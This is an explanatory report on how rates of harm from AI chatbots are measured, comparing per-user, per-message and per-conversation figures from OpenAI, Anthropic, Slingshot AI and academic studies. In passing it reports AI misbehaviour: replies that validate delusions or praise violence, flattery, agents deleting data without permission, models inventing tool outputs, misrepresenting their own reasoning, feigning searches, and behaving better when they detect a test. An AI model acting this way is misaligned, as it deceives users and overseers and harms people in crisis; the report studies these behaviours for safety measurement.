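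In the second study, a randomised trial, participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, practical or open-ended conversations. Most participants did little more than the minimum, but a small group used the chatbot for far longer. The heaviest users ended the trial socialising less and depending more on the chatbot.

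The study doesn't establish that heavy use caused the decline. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation but let people choose how long they used it, and a person who was becoming isolated might have turned to the chatbot more. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished, and those who left may have differed from those who stayed. The results still give a good reason to publish risk separately for light and heavy users, because a single average would mostly describe the light ones. Unequal use also changes how many people a given number of failures affects over a year.

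### The same answer can be safe for one person and dangerous for another

The harm a drug does depends partly on who takes it, since a dose that suits a healthy adult can poison someone with failing kidneys. Most units for reporting risk reflect only the product and its use. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested whether advice from AI can similarly be safe for one person and harmful to another.

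Researchers collected questions about health and personal finance, based on what people ask on Reddit, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might be in debt, chronically ill and isolated. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with a client's profile.

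Without a client profile, the answers' safety ratings averaged about 5 (safe). With the profile of a highly vulnerable client, the same answers averaged about 3 (somewhat unsafe). For clients of low vulnerability, the ratings stayed at 5 or rose to 6. For clients of moderate vulnerability, they fell by about one point on health questions and barely fell on financial ones.

Giving the chatbot facts about the client did not close the gap. The researchers tested this because real users may mention their circumstances, which could let the chatbot adapt. They added one, three or five facts to each question. One version used the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety, and the other used those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to disclose.

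The size of the gap depends on o3's ratings, which Kempermann and colleagues didn't validate against a large set of human ratings. They describe the work as exploratory. The scores aren't probabilities of injury, so nobody can convert the drop from 5 to 3 into extra harms per user-year. But the gap was in the same direction for all three models in both fields, which makes it hard to defend a safety rating that assumes an average user.

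Other evidence on vulnerability is more mixed. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* cites research on adolescents in which social media use was associated with better well-being for some, worse for others and little difference for the rest. An average over that group would be nearly meaningless. The paper also warns that splitting people into subgroups can produce unreliable findings if the study isn't designed for it. A researcher who checks enough subgroups will eventually find one that, by chance, appears to have been harmed.

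Vulnerability matters most when the conversation concerns a crisis. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had allegedly contributed to serious harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They turned each case into 120 fictional scenarios by varying the user's age, sex, income and circumstances, for a total of 2,160.

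For every scenario, GPT-5 wrote the user's side of a conversation that moved from ordinary chat through three to five stages of a worsening crisis. The researchers fed these messages to four models: GPT-5, Google's Gemma 3 27B, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Euryale, a version of Llama that enthusiasts adapted for role-play. This produced 157,054 pairs of messages and replies. Excluding the opening exchanges, which contained no crisis yet, GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply made harm more likely, less likely or neither.

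About 37 percent of the judged replies made the situation worse and 53 percent improved it. On average across the six types of harm, GPT-5 improved the situation in 86.7 percent of its replies and Euryale in 25.8 percent. Replies were worst in scenarios involving homicide and addiction, and best in those involving depression. In one homicide scenario, a user described shoving her father into a table. GPT-5 asked whether he was breathing and told her to call for help, while Gemma praised her for defending herself.

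The 37 percent is a rate for scripted crises and does not apply directly to ordinary use. Among replies that had a clear effect, the share that helped rose from 52 percent in the first stage to 65 percent in the fourth, which suggests that the models did worse early on, when distress is easier to miss. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues stress a weaker piece of evidence, that 54.8 percent of harmful replies came in the first two stages. Those are half of all the stages, so with similar numbers of messages in each stage, they would produce about half of the harmful replies even if the models did equally well throughout.

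### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Unlike a car, a chatbot can become more dangerous because of what its user said to it an hour ago, since it generates each reply from the conversation so far and may also draw on earlier conversations. The user's state of mind also changes between message 3 and message 300.

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), Morrin, a psychiatric researcher at King's College London, argues that evaluators should assess the whole dialogue rather than each message separately. Morrin describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. Such a user may sleep less, see fewer people and spend more of the day with the chatbot, even though every message would pass a content filter.

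Most tests would miss harm that develops over a long conversation. Newer multi-turn tests often stop at five turns, according to Morrin, whereas harmful spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges. In one case that Morrin cites, a 16-year-old in California died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT that included more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. A failure rate measured over five turns is a poor guide to the risk in conversations that long.

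There is also direct evidence that models can get worse as conversations lengthen. Morrin describes results that OpenAI published in October 2025 from a 40-turn test on suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the number of earlier messages grew, but the October version was more stable. Such a decline means that p rises within a conversation, but the October version's improvement suggests that developers can fix at least part of the problem.

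Risk can also be spread across chats. A user might hint at a plan to hurt someone in one chat and, a week later, ask an innocent-looking question about that person's routine in another. OpenAI tries to catch such cases by having a model write short safety notes about earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can consult later. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that updates of this kind improved the then-default model's safe responses across conversations by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others, on deliberately difficult test cases.

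Those percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rate. A 50 percent increase in safe responses would cut failures by three quarters if the safe rate rose from 60 to 90 percent, but by only an eighth if it rose from 20 to 30 percent.

To report risk per conversation, researchers have to decide where a conversation ends. ChatGPT users can start a new chat at any time or keep one going for months. If each chat counted as one exposure, a three-message question about pasta would count the same as a 3,000-message relationship. Morrin recommends recording when warning signs first appear and how they develop, turn by turn. Researchers could then report the risk at 10, 100 or 1,000 messages, much as cancer researchers report survival at one and five years.

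Archiwaranguprok and colleagues simulated crises in long conversations, but their experiment measures the quality of single replies, so it doesn't settle how much the course of a conversation matters. The models saw the whole history, but GPT-5 had written the user's messages in advance, so no reply could calm or inflame the user. The judge saw a description of the scenario but no earlier messages.

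Transcripts are also limited because two people can write nearly identical messages in very different states of mind, and Morrin notes that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. Morrin therefore wants researchers to ask users after a conversation about their certainty, sleep and urge to continue, and to link donated transcripts with health records. Of these, only the linked records would supply the count of hospital admissions or injuries, for a known amount of use, that a risk figure needs.

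Using an AI system for a long time isn't harmful in itself. A person learning algebra may talk to a chatbot every evening for a year and get better at it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* cites studies in which people felt less lonely for a while after using AI companions. Researchers who count harm over long periods therefore have to say in advance which outcome they consider harmful, or they risk counting every change in a frequent user as harm.

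### One update changes the risk for everyone

When a carmaker fits a defective brake, it endangers only the buyers of that car model, and new designs take years to spread through a country's cars. But an AI company can replace the model behind a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people within days. Chatterji and colleagues list six models that ChatGPT had used by 2025, and mention occasional changes to the models' weights and to the standing instructions that accompany every query.

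Shared updates make the yearly total of harms much less predictable. If the invented chatbot's 50,000 harms a year were independent, chance alone would move the total by only a few hundred. Suppose one update multiplies the risk per message by ten and the company withdraws it after four days. Those four days would cause about 5,500 harms instead of the usual 550, and the extra harms would equal about a tenth of the usual yearly total. Such an update is plausible. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering.

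Insurers dislike such risks, as they dislike earthquakes, because all the claims arrive together. Model updates also make the risk harder to measure. A drug trial can add up patient-years over a decade because the pill stays the same. A user-year of ChatGPT may cover several models, and a rate for the whole year describes none of them. Companies can start a new count with every version, which is practical for common faults. The invented chatbot gives about 14,000 undesired responses a day, so a company that could detect them automatically would notice a doubling almost at once. Injuries are much rarer and are discovered much later, often after the company has replaced the model.

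### Harm to people who never used the system

In August 2025, a 56-year-old man killed his mother and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to Morrin, the chatbot had appeared several times to validate his belief that his mother was poisoning and spying on him. A figure for the risk to users would leave out her death, although any count of deaths connected with the chatbot would include it.

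Road statistics include everyone who dies. About a fifth of the people killed on American roads are pedestrians or cyclists, and their deaths count towards the rate per vehicle mile even though they weren't driving. This rate is a good measure of how much harm driving does, but it doesn't give the risk to a driver, which is lower, or the risk to a pedestrian.

As with some other hazards, the risk that AI poses to bystanders can be stated per user or per bystander. Suppose a country has 100 million chatbot users and 200 million other residents, and conversations with the chatbot contribute to 200 injuries a year among the non-users. That is one injury a year for every 500,000 users, but the average non-user's yearly risk is 1 in a million. The first figure is more useful for judging the product, and the second for judging the risk to each bystander.

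Starr's distinction between chosen and imposed risk is a reason to keep these figures separate from the risk to users. A person who confides in a chatbot has chosen to use it, even if they don't know how large the risk is, but the man's mother hadn't chosen anything. Keeping the figures separate is even more important for deliberate misuse, in which the user intends the harm.

### Are rates per use still the fairest way to compare models?

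A developer might accept all of this and still object to comparing models by harm per user or by total harm, because it has more control over how its model replies than over who signs up and what they are going through. Harm per user would penalise a chatbot that attracts people in distress, even if it treated them better than any rival did. Total harm would penalise popularity. In Yu and colleagues' estimate for US teenagers, for example, OpenAI's burden was larger mainly because it had a larger share of use.

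The simulated crises lend some support to this view. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that users' age, sex and income together explained only 3.1 percent of the variation in whether replies helped or harmed, compared with 96.1 percent for what they call system-level factors. But those factors include the type of harm and the stage of the crisis as well as the model, so the 96.1 percent isn't a measure of the model's importance. All the simulated users were also in crisis, so the experiment compared groups such as teenagers and pensioners in crisis but didn't compare vulnerable people with everyone else.

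The developer's argument is sound for comparing two models' replies, provided that both models are given the same cases. It is weaker for comparing products, because a company influences how much and in what ways people use its chatbot. In the trial by Phang and colleagues, the most common setting among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no prescribed task. If design choices keep people talking for longer, a rate per message does not count the additional exposure, even though the developer helped cause it.

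A chatbot design that prolongs conversations can lower the rate of harm per message without making users any safer. Suppose two chatbots each harm one person per million conversations, but the first averages 10 messages per conversation and the second, which ends every reply with a question, averages 20. The second has half the rate per message. A rate per conversation avoids this error but misses the added risk from a design that brings people back for more conversations. Only a rate per user over a period accounts for both effects, and it needs adjusting for the kinds of people who use each product, just as a comparison between hospitals does when their patients differ.

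Even Morrin considers checks on individual replies essential for acute hazards. If a chatbot tells someone the lethal dose of a drug, it makes little difference whether it does so in the second message or the two-hundredth. For such faults, a rate per interaction allows a fair comparison and measures the danger well.

### What carries over from other fields

The most useful practice to borrow is the airlines' practice of measuring risk per flight. They do this because the danger lies in taking off and landing, and the comparable moment for a chatbot is the sensitive interaction. A million programmers signing up would change the failure rate per message but not the rate per sensitive interaction. Safety engineers apply the same idea when they measure failures per demand, and they need to switch to failures per hour only for faults that persist.

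Person-time works well for harm that builds up slowly, as long as the count restarts with each model and separates light users from heavy ones. It would also be useful for developers to publish two failure rates, as is done for contraceptives, one under controlled conditions and one from ordinary use. Meta's share of views is more limited because it can measure faults in a single reply but not harm that builds up over a hundred acceptable ones.

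Total use is a much worse guide to risk for AI than for driving. Almost any driver takes on some additional risk by driving another thousand miles, but sending another thousand messages about spreadsheets adds practically none for an AI user. AI companies also cannot wait for a year of casualty data before judging a design, as road agencies do, because most people will be using a different model by the time the data is available.

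## What do the developers' published figures count?

The main figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published from real conversations describe the state of chatbot users or the quality of the chatbot's replies, not the number of people injured.

### OpenAI's figures per user and per message

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users showed three kinds of warning sign, and gave each estimate per user and per message.

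| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent, explicit signs only | 0.15% | not given |
| Suicidal ideation or intent, explicit or implicit signs | not given | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of messages is smaller than the share of users because one worrying message is enough to count a person for the week, while all their other messages add to the total number of messages. ChatGPT users sent about 26 messages a week each in mid-2025. Ten thousand users would therefore send 260,000 messages a week, of which 26 would show signs of psychosis or mania. These would come from seven people, or nearly four messages each. The same calculation for emotional attachment gives about five messages per person. These results are rough because a share published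 as 0.01 percent could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015 percent, which would mean between two and six messages per person for psychosis or mania.

This calculation doesn't work for suicide, because the 0.05 percent of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thinking, while the 0.15 percent of users includes only people who gave explicit signs of planning or intent. For example, a message saying that the writer's family would be better off without them might count towards the first figure without its writer counting towards the second. The share of users who gave any sign of suicidal thinking is probably higher than 0.15 percent, but OpenAI didn't publish it.

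The shares also can't be added together, because some users show more than one sign. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put the number showing emotional dependence or plans for self-harm in the millions. That is right only if few people showed both.

All of these are signs in users, and most could be present whatever the chatbot replied. Emotional attachment is a partial exception, since nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it. OpenAI's definition covers attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, which many people would call a harm in itself. But a user who has withdrawn from friends may have done so before starting to use ChatGPT.

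### A 91 percent score and the missing rate in traffic

To work out from signs of distress how much harm the chatbot caused, an analyst also needs to know how often it replied badly. For real traffic, OpenAI gave only the change in that rate since the August 2025 version of GPT-5. It estimated that substandard replies had become 65 percent less common both in difficult conversations about mental health and in those about suicide and self-harm, and about 80 percent less common in those about emotional reliance.

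These reductions don't show how many substandard replies remain. At 2.6 billion messages a day, about 1.3 million would show signs of suicidal thinking. If 10 percent of ChatGPT's replies to those messages had been substandard, a 65 percent reduction would still leave about 45,000 substandard replies a day, compared with about 4,500 if 1 percent had been.

OpenAI did publish absolute scores for its tests. The new model's 91 percent on hard conversations about suicide and self-harm was up from 77 percent for its predecessor, though neither score represents ordinary traffic. The tests also showed larger improvements than real traffic in two of the three areas:

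| Area | Failures on hard tests, old and new model | Reduction on tests | Estimated reduction in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 73% and 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% and 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% and 3% | 94% | 80% |

A pass on these tests doesn't mean that a reply was helpful. In an addendum to its description of GPT-5, OpenAI lists a score of 0.926 for mental health, evidently the same result as the 92 percent it announced. The score is the share of replies that OpenAI did not class as disallowed under its policies, so a dull reply that breaks no rule could pass. Experts also disagree about what a good reply is. Clinicians who judged the same replies as desirable or undesirable agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

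Test scores and traffic rates can differ widely, as they do for a later model, GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model failed on 17.8 percent of hard prompts about harassment. In a simulation based on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI estimated that 0.056 percent of its replies might break the harassment policy. The rate on the hard prompts is about 320 times as high, probably mostly because few ordinary conversations involve anything close to harassment.

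*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compares test results with actual use for Ash, a mental-health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work. They asked Ash 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, and it answered directly 11.27 percent of the time, compared with 54.4 percent for GPT-5. These percentages are poor measures of failure, because a direct answer to a low-risk question can be right. GPT-5 always answered directly when clinicians had rated a question's risk very low, and never when they had rated it very high.

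The researchers then examined 20,000 real conversations from September and December 2025. A language model checked each conversation four times for mentions of suicide or self-injury. Clinical psychologists read the conversations that it flagged but that Ash's own safety classifier had missed. They found no suicidal user who had not received crisis resources, but they did find three mentions of non-suicidal self-injury after which the user received none. Those three mentions amount to 0.015 percent of all the conversations, or 0.38 percent of those that the language model flagged.

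Most of the difference between 11.27 and 0.015 percent comes from what was counted and which safeguards were in place, not from how realistic the test was. The test counted direct answers to questions about suicide, while the audit counted missed offers of help, and most of the 20,000 conversations gave Ash no occasion to offer any. The test also ran Ash without the separate safety classifier, which shows users a banner with crisis resources. The 0.38 percent is a fairer figure to compare with a test score, but it is a minimum, because the psychologists never saw cases that both the language model and the classifier had missed. With only three events, chance alone could also put the true rate anywhere from about a fifth of the measured rate to three times that rate.

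### Why rare signs produce many false alarms

No company can have people read billions of messages, so automated classifiers do most of the counting. OpenAI describes a trade-off between precision, the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the classifier flags. To catch enough unsafe conversations, it has to accept some false alarms.

False alarms matter most when the condition is rare. Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of real cases and wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 of the others. Applied to a million users or messages, it would give these results:

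| True share | Real cases | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 950 | 98% |
| 0.15% | 1,500 | 1,350 | 1,000 | 57% |
| 0.07% | 700 | 630 | 1,000 | 39% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. The number of false flags barely changes, because almost everyone is still healthy, while the number of real cases falls. An analyst who simply counted the flags would report 0.16 percent when the true rate is 0.07 percent, and 0.11 percent when it is 0.01 percent.

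The published share depends on the true share in this way:

published share = recall × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

An analyst can calculate the true share from the published one only if the classifier's error rates are known accurately. Suppose the published share is 0.15 percent and recall is 90 percent. With no false alarms, the true share is 0.17 percent. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, the true share is 0.056 percent, a third as large. OpenAI gave neither precision nor recall with its October figures, and didn't say whether it had corrected them for errors. It said that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on such numbers, and that its estimates may change materially.

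Counting users can make the error from false alarms worse, because each person has many chances of being wrongly flagged. If OpenAI counted a user as soon as a classifier flagged any one of their 26 weekly messages, a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 17,000 per message would flag 0.15 percent of users even if there were no real cases. A company can reduce this error by having a second, more careful model check whatever the first one flags, as Slingshot AI does for Ash.

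Human reviewers can measure precision by reading only a few hundred flagged messages. Recall is much harder to measure. In the bottom row of the table, the classifier misses ten real cases among almost a million unflagged messages, so a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 of them to find one.

### Anthropic's count of conversations

Anthropic's study of Claude used the conversation as its unit. Sharma and colleagues examined how often a chatbot might lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They call these outcomes disempowerment.

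A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from none to severe. It rated 0.076 percent of conversations severe for potential to distort reality. These include some in which Claude supplied invented information, as well as those in which it confirmed a delusion.

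Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or does afterwards. They compare it with a doctor's influence over a patient, which could mislead the patient but usually doesn't. They found signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent of conversations. For instance, some users told Claude that they regretted sending a message it had drafted. They found no signs that users had adopted value judgements that weren't their own, but they warn against reading much into this.

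The estimate that 0.076 percent of conversations were severe cases is less precise than it looks. Over 95 percent of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that measure counts a mix-up between moderate and severe as agreement, and the severe rate depends on that boundary. About 1,140 conversations were rated severe, and at least 6,000 more were rated as having moderate potential to distort reality. If the model had wrongly rated 600 moderate conversations as severe, the true rate would be about half the published one. The filter also missed roughly a tenth of the moderate and severe cases. The study's confidence intervals account for sampling error, which is small with 1.5 million conversations, but not for these rating and filtering errors. Sharma and colleagues say that their results aren't high-precision estimates.

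Readers also can't convert the rate into one per message without knowing how long the conversations were. In one group of severe cases, Claude spent 30 to 50 or more exchanges supporting users' beliefs that they were being persecuted. If severe conversations averaged 40 exchanges and all conversations averaged five, the severe ones would contain about 0.6 percent of all exchanges, eight times their share of conversations.

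The published figures don't show that Claude's users are more troubled than ChatGPT's, although the share of Claude conversations showing severe vulnerability, about 1 in 300, is larger than ChatGPT's 0.15 percent. Anthropic's category includes abuse, bereavement and other crises as well as suicidal intent, and its figure is a share of conversations, not of people. Sharma and colleagues expect their own rates to vary substantially between companies, because both the models and their users differ.

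### What privacy costs

Sharma and colleagues couldn't calculate a rate per user because privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. The roughly 1,140 severe conversations may have come from as many people, or from 100 people with about 11 each. Someone whose delusion grows over 20 short chats might not be counted if each chat looks harmless on its own. The researchers also couldn't connect advice in one chat with its results in another. If a user left a partner on Claude's advice and opened a new chat a week later to say how badly it went, they would look like someone with an ordinary relationship problem.

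The restrictions also limit research on past conversations. Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for a limited time, so the researchers studied earlier months using conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or down. People choose which conversations to rate, and the researchers think problematic ones may be overrepresented.

There are good reasons for the restrictions. To count people over a year, a company needs to record which accounts its classifiers have flagged. Blackmailers could exploit a list of people who have discussed suicide or believe that the police are following them, and a court could order the company to hand it over. Users who knew about such a list might also say less, giving the chatbot fewer chances to direct them to help.

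OpenAI's weekly figures show that a company can count users as well as messages. To count users, it has to know which messages came from the same account, and keeping those links long enough for a yearly figure is harder.

Sampling would reduce the danger. A company with 800 million weekly users could follow a random 1 in 1,000 of them, keep the other 99.9 percent off the list, and delete the records at the end of the year. At a rate of 0.15 percent, about 1,200 of the 800,000 people followed would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which is enough to estimate how many show them again.

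Another option is to ask users for permission. Stamatis and colleagues used de-identified transcripts from people who had opted in, with approval from a university ethics board, so psychologists could read the conversations themselves. But people who agree may differ from those who refuse, and someone ashamed of what they told a chatbot is presumably less likely to agree. Requiring consent also makes the sample smaller, and in a panel of 20,000 ChatGPT users, only about 30 would show explicit suicidal signs in a given week. Stamatis and colleagues reported their results per conversation, so their study doesn't show how many people were affected.

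### What OpenAI's 2026 system cards count

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests, usually at release. OpenAI's cards still give scores on hard prompts, but in several OpenAI also forecasts how often a model will break each policy in ordinary use. To make these forecasts, it takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model write a new final reply, and checks the result with automated graders.

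OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives rates per 100,000 conversation turns. The company expected about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in that family, to break its harassment policy. For mental health it expected about 20, down from about 30 for GPT-5.5. At the harassment rate, someone who sends 1,350 messages a year, or 26 a week, would receive 0.12 harassing replies a year on average. The rate doesn't show whether one user in nine receives one such reply or one user in 900 receives a hundred. The forecasts cover only text conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and they apply to the model without the product's filters and other safeguards.

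Rates from different cards can't be used to track progress. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534 percent of outputs would not violate the harassment policy, which is about 47 violations per 100,000. The estimate was 56 for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI changed its method between those last two estimates, which differ by a factor of about six, and says the newer figures aren't comparable with those in the GPT-5.5 card. When it ran both models through the new method, it found no statistically significant difference in harassment.

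Dividing one published rate by another can also give a meaningless result. In October 2025, OpenAI found signs of psychosis or mania in 10 of every 100,000 messages, and in July 2026 it forecast that 20 of every 100,000 replies would break its mental-health policy. Dividing the second rate by the first would imply that ChatGPT responds badly to 200 percent of messages showing signs of psychosis or mania, which is impossible. The policy presumably covers far more than psychosis and mania, and the two estimates come from different years and methods.

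Scores on hard prompts are also a poor way to track progress over time. OpenAI reported a self-harm score of 93.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, compared with 91 percent in October 2025. This small difference doesn't show how much the models improved, because OpenAI revises its prompts and graders and chooses cases that its models still get wrong.

In other tests, a language model plays a distressed user and adapts to the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of replies in these conversations that were safe. With 20 replies per conversation, a score of 95 percent could mean one unsafe reply in every conversation, or all unsafe replies in one conversation out of 20. A clinician would probably treat those two results very differently.

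The same card also gives a rate per task. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI agents, with another model simulating the responses of the computer systems involved. In 34 of them, or 0.063 percent, an automated monitor flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission. OpenAI says these results are more useful for judging risk inside the company than for measuring safety among its customers.

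The table compares the main figures from the three developers. None of them covers a full year or counts injured people.

| Developer | Event | Denominator | Period | Value | What cannot be derived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible psychosis or mania | Active users; messages | One week for users; not stated for messages | 0.07%; 0.01% | How often ChatGPT replied badly |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Active users | One week | 0.15% | Number of different people in a year |
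| OpenAI | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent | Messages | Not stated | 0.05% | Share of users who gave any such sign |
| OpenAI | Heightened emotional attachment | Active users; messages | One week for users; not stated for messages | 0.15%; 0.03% | Whether ChatGPT caused it |
| Anthropic | Severe potential to distort reality | Conversations | 12–19 December 2025 | 0.076% | Number of users; how many came to harm |
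| Anthropic | Severe vulnerability in the user | Conversations | 12–19 December 2025 | About 1 in 300 | Whether Claude helped or made things worse |
| Slingshot AI | Mention of self-injury with no crisis response | Conversations of consenting users | September and December 2025 | 0.015% | Rate per user; cases that every check missed |
| OpenAI | Reply that breaks the harassment policy | ChatGPT turns | Forecast, July 2026 | 8.6 per 100,000 | Rate with all safeguards; share of users affected |
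| OpenAI | Reply that breaks the mental-health policy | ChatGPT turns | Forecast, July 2026 | About 20 per 100,000 | Failure rate among users in distress |
| OpenAI | Agent behaviour that a user would strongly object to | Internal coding tasks | Simulation, September 2026 | 0.063% | Rate among customers; damage done |

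## How well do tests before release predict rates in use?

OpenAI's forecasts of policy violations per 100,000 turns come from a method called Deployment Simulation, in which a new model answers messages that people sent to an old one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with how often the models misbehaved after release. The researchers work at OpenAI, and outsiders can't repeat the main comparison because it requires private conversations.

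### How Deployment Simulation works

The researchers follow five steps:

1. They draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message.
2. They delete everything after that message, including the current model's reply, and have the new model write a reply instead.
3. They run an automated search of the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
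4. They fix the instructions for their automated graders, which then check each new reply for every tracked behaviour. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose someone has exchanged ten messages with GPT-5.2 about a failing marriage and then asks whether to leave. The researchers keep the conversation but remove GPT-5.2's answer to that question and have GPT-5.4 answer instead. If 40 of 100,000 replies produced this way break the harassment policy, the forecast for GPT-5.4 is 40 per 100,000 turns.

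Williams and colleagues studied the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories of behaviour they tracked, eleven concern content that OpenAI disallows, such as harassment or the reinforcement of delusions, and nine concern other misconduct, such as inventing a tool's output.

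Real conversations also make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual, which would make the measured failure rate too low. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as ordinary use or tests. It labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9 to 100 percent across six groups of conventional tests.

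### How close the forecasts came

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One uses the hard prompts that produced scores such as the 91 percent for suicide and self-harm, and the other assumes that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the previous one.

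In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the hard prompts in 7, about what chance would give. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the prompts, so the scores could not predict a direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and the hard prompts in seven of ten. The simulation still did better, but ten cases are too few to show by how much.

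The simulation's predictions were not significantly better than assuming that rates would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the observed rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which makes the old rate hard to improve on. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, because it includes only categories where the old rate was wrong by at least that factor, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

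The quality of the GPT-5.4 forecasts varied widely between categories. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 turns.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's output | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
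| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool outputs about three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, where the observed rate was 21 times the forecast. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search.

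The forecast error for emotional reliance was smaller but probably matters more for users. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall slightly, but it rose to two and a half times its old level. Someone who sends 1,350 messages a year would expect 0.14 such replies a year at the forecast rate and 0.43 at the observed rate.

The forecasts for disallowed content also tended to be too low. For the nine categories with figures for three successive releases, 18 of the 27 forecasts were below the observed rate and 8 were above it. The observed harassment rate was between 1.7 and 1.9 times the forecast in all three releases. An error this consistent is easy to correct. If OpenAI had multiplied the GPT-5.4 harassment forecast by the average of the two earlier ratios, the result would have been within about 10 percent of the observed rate.

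Some of the results depend on changes that Williams and colleagues made after the release of GPT-5.4. Their first forecasts, filed on 6 March 2026 before the release, did not significantly outperform the hard prompts (p = 0.13). They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the observed rates. The new forecasts did significantly outperform the hard prompts (p = 0.006), but the result weakened (p = 0.047) when the team, having seen the observed rates, corrected two errors in the figures for the simpler forecasts. They say that this result should not count as confirmatory. The March result is the best guide to what OpenAI could have known when it decided to release the model.

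### Where the errors come from

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own traffic. Since the messages were now the right ones, any remaining difference from the observed rates came from how the simulation produced replies. This accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's own, and they have since fixed this.

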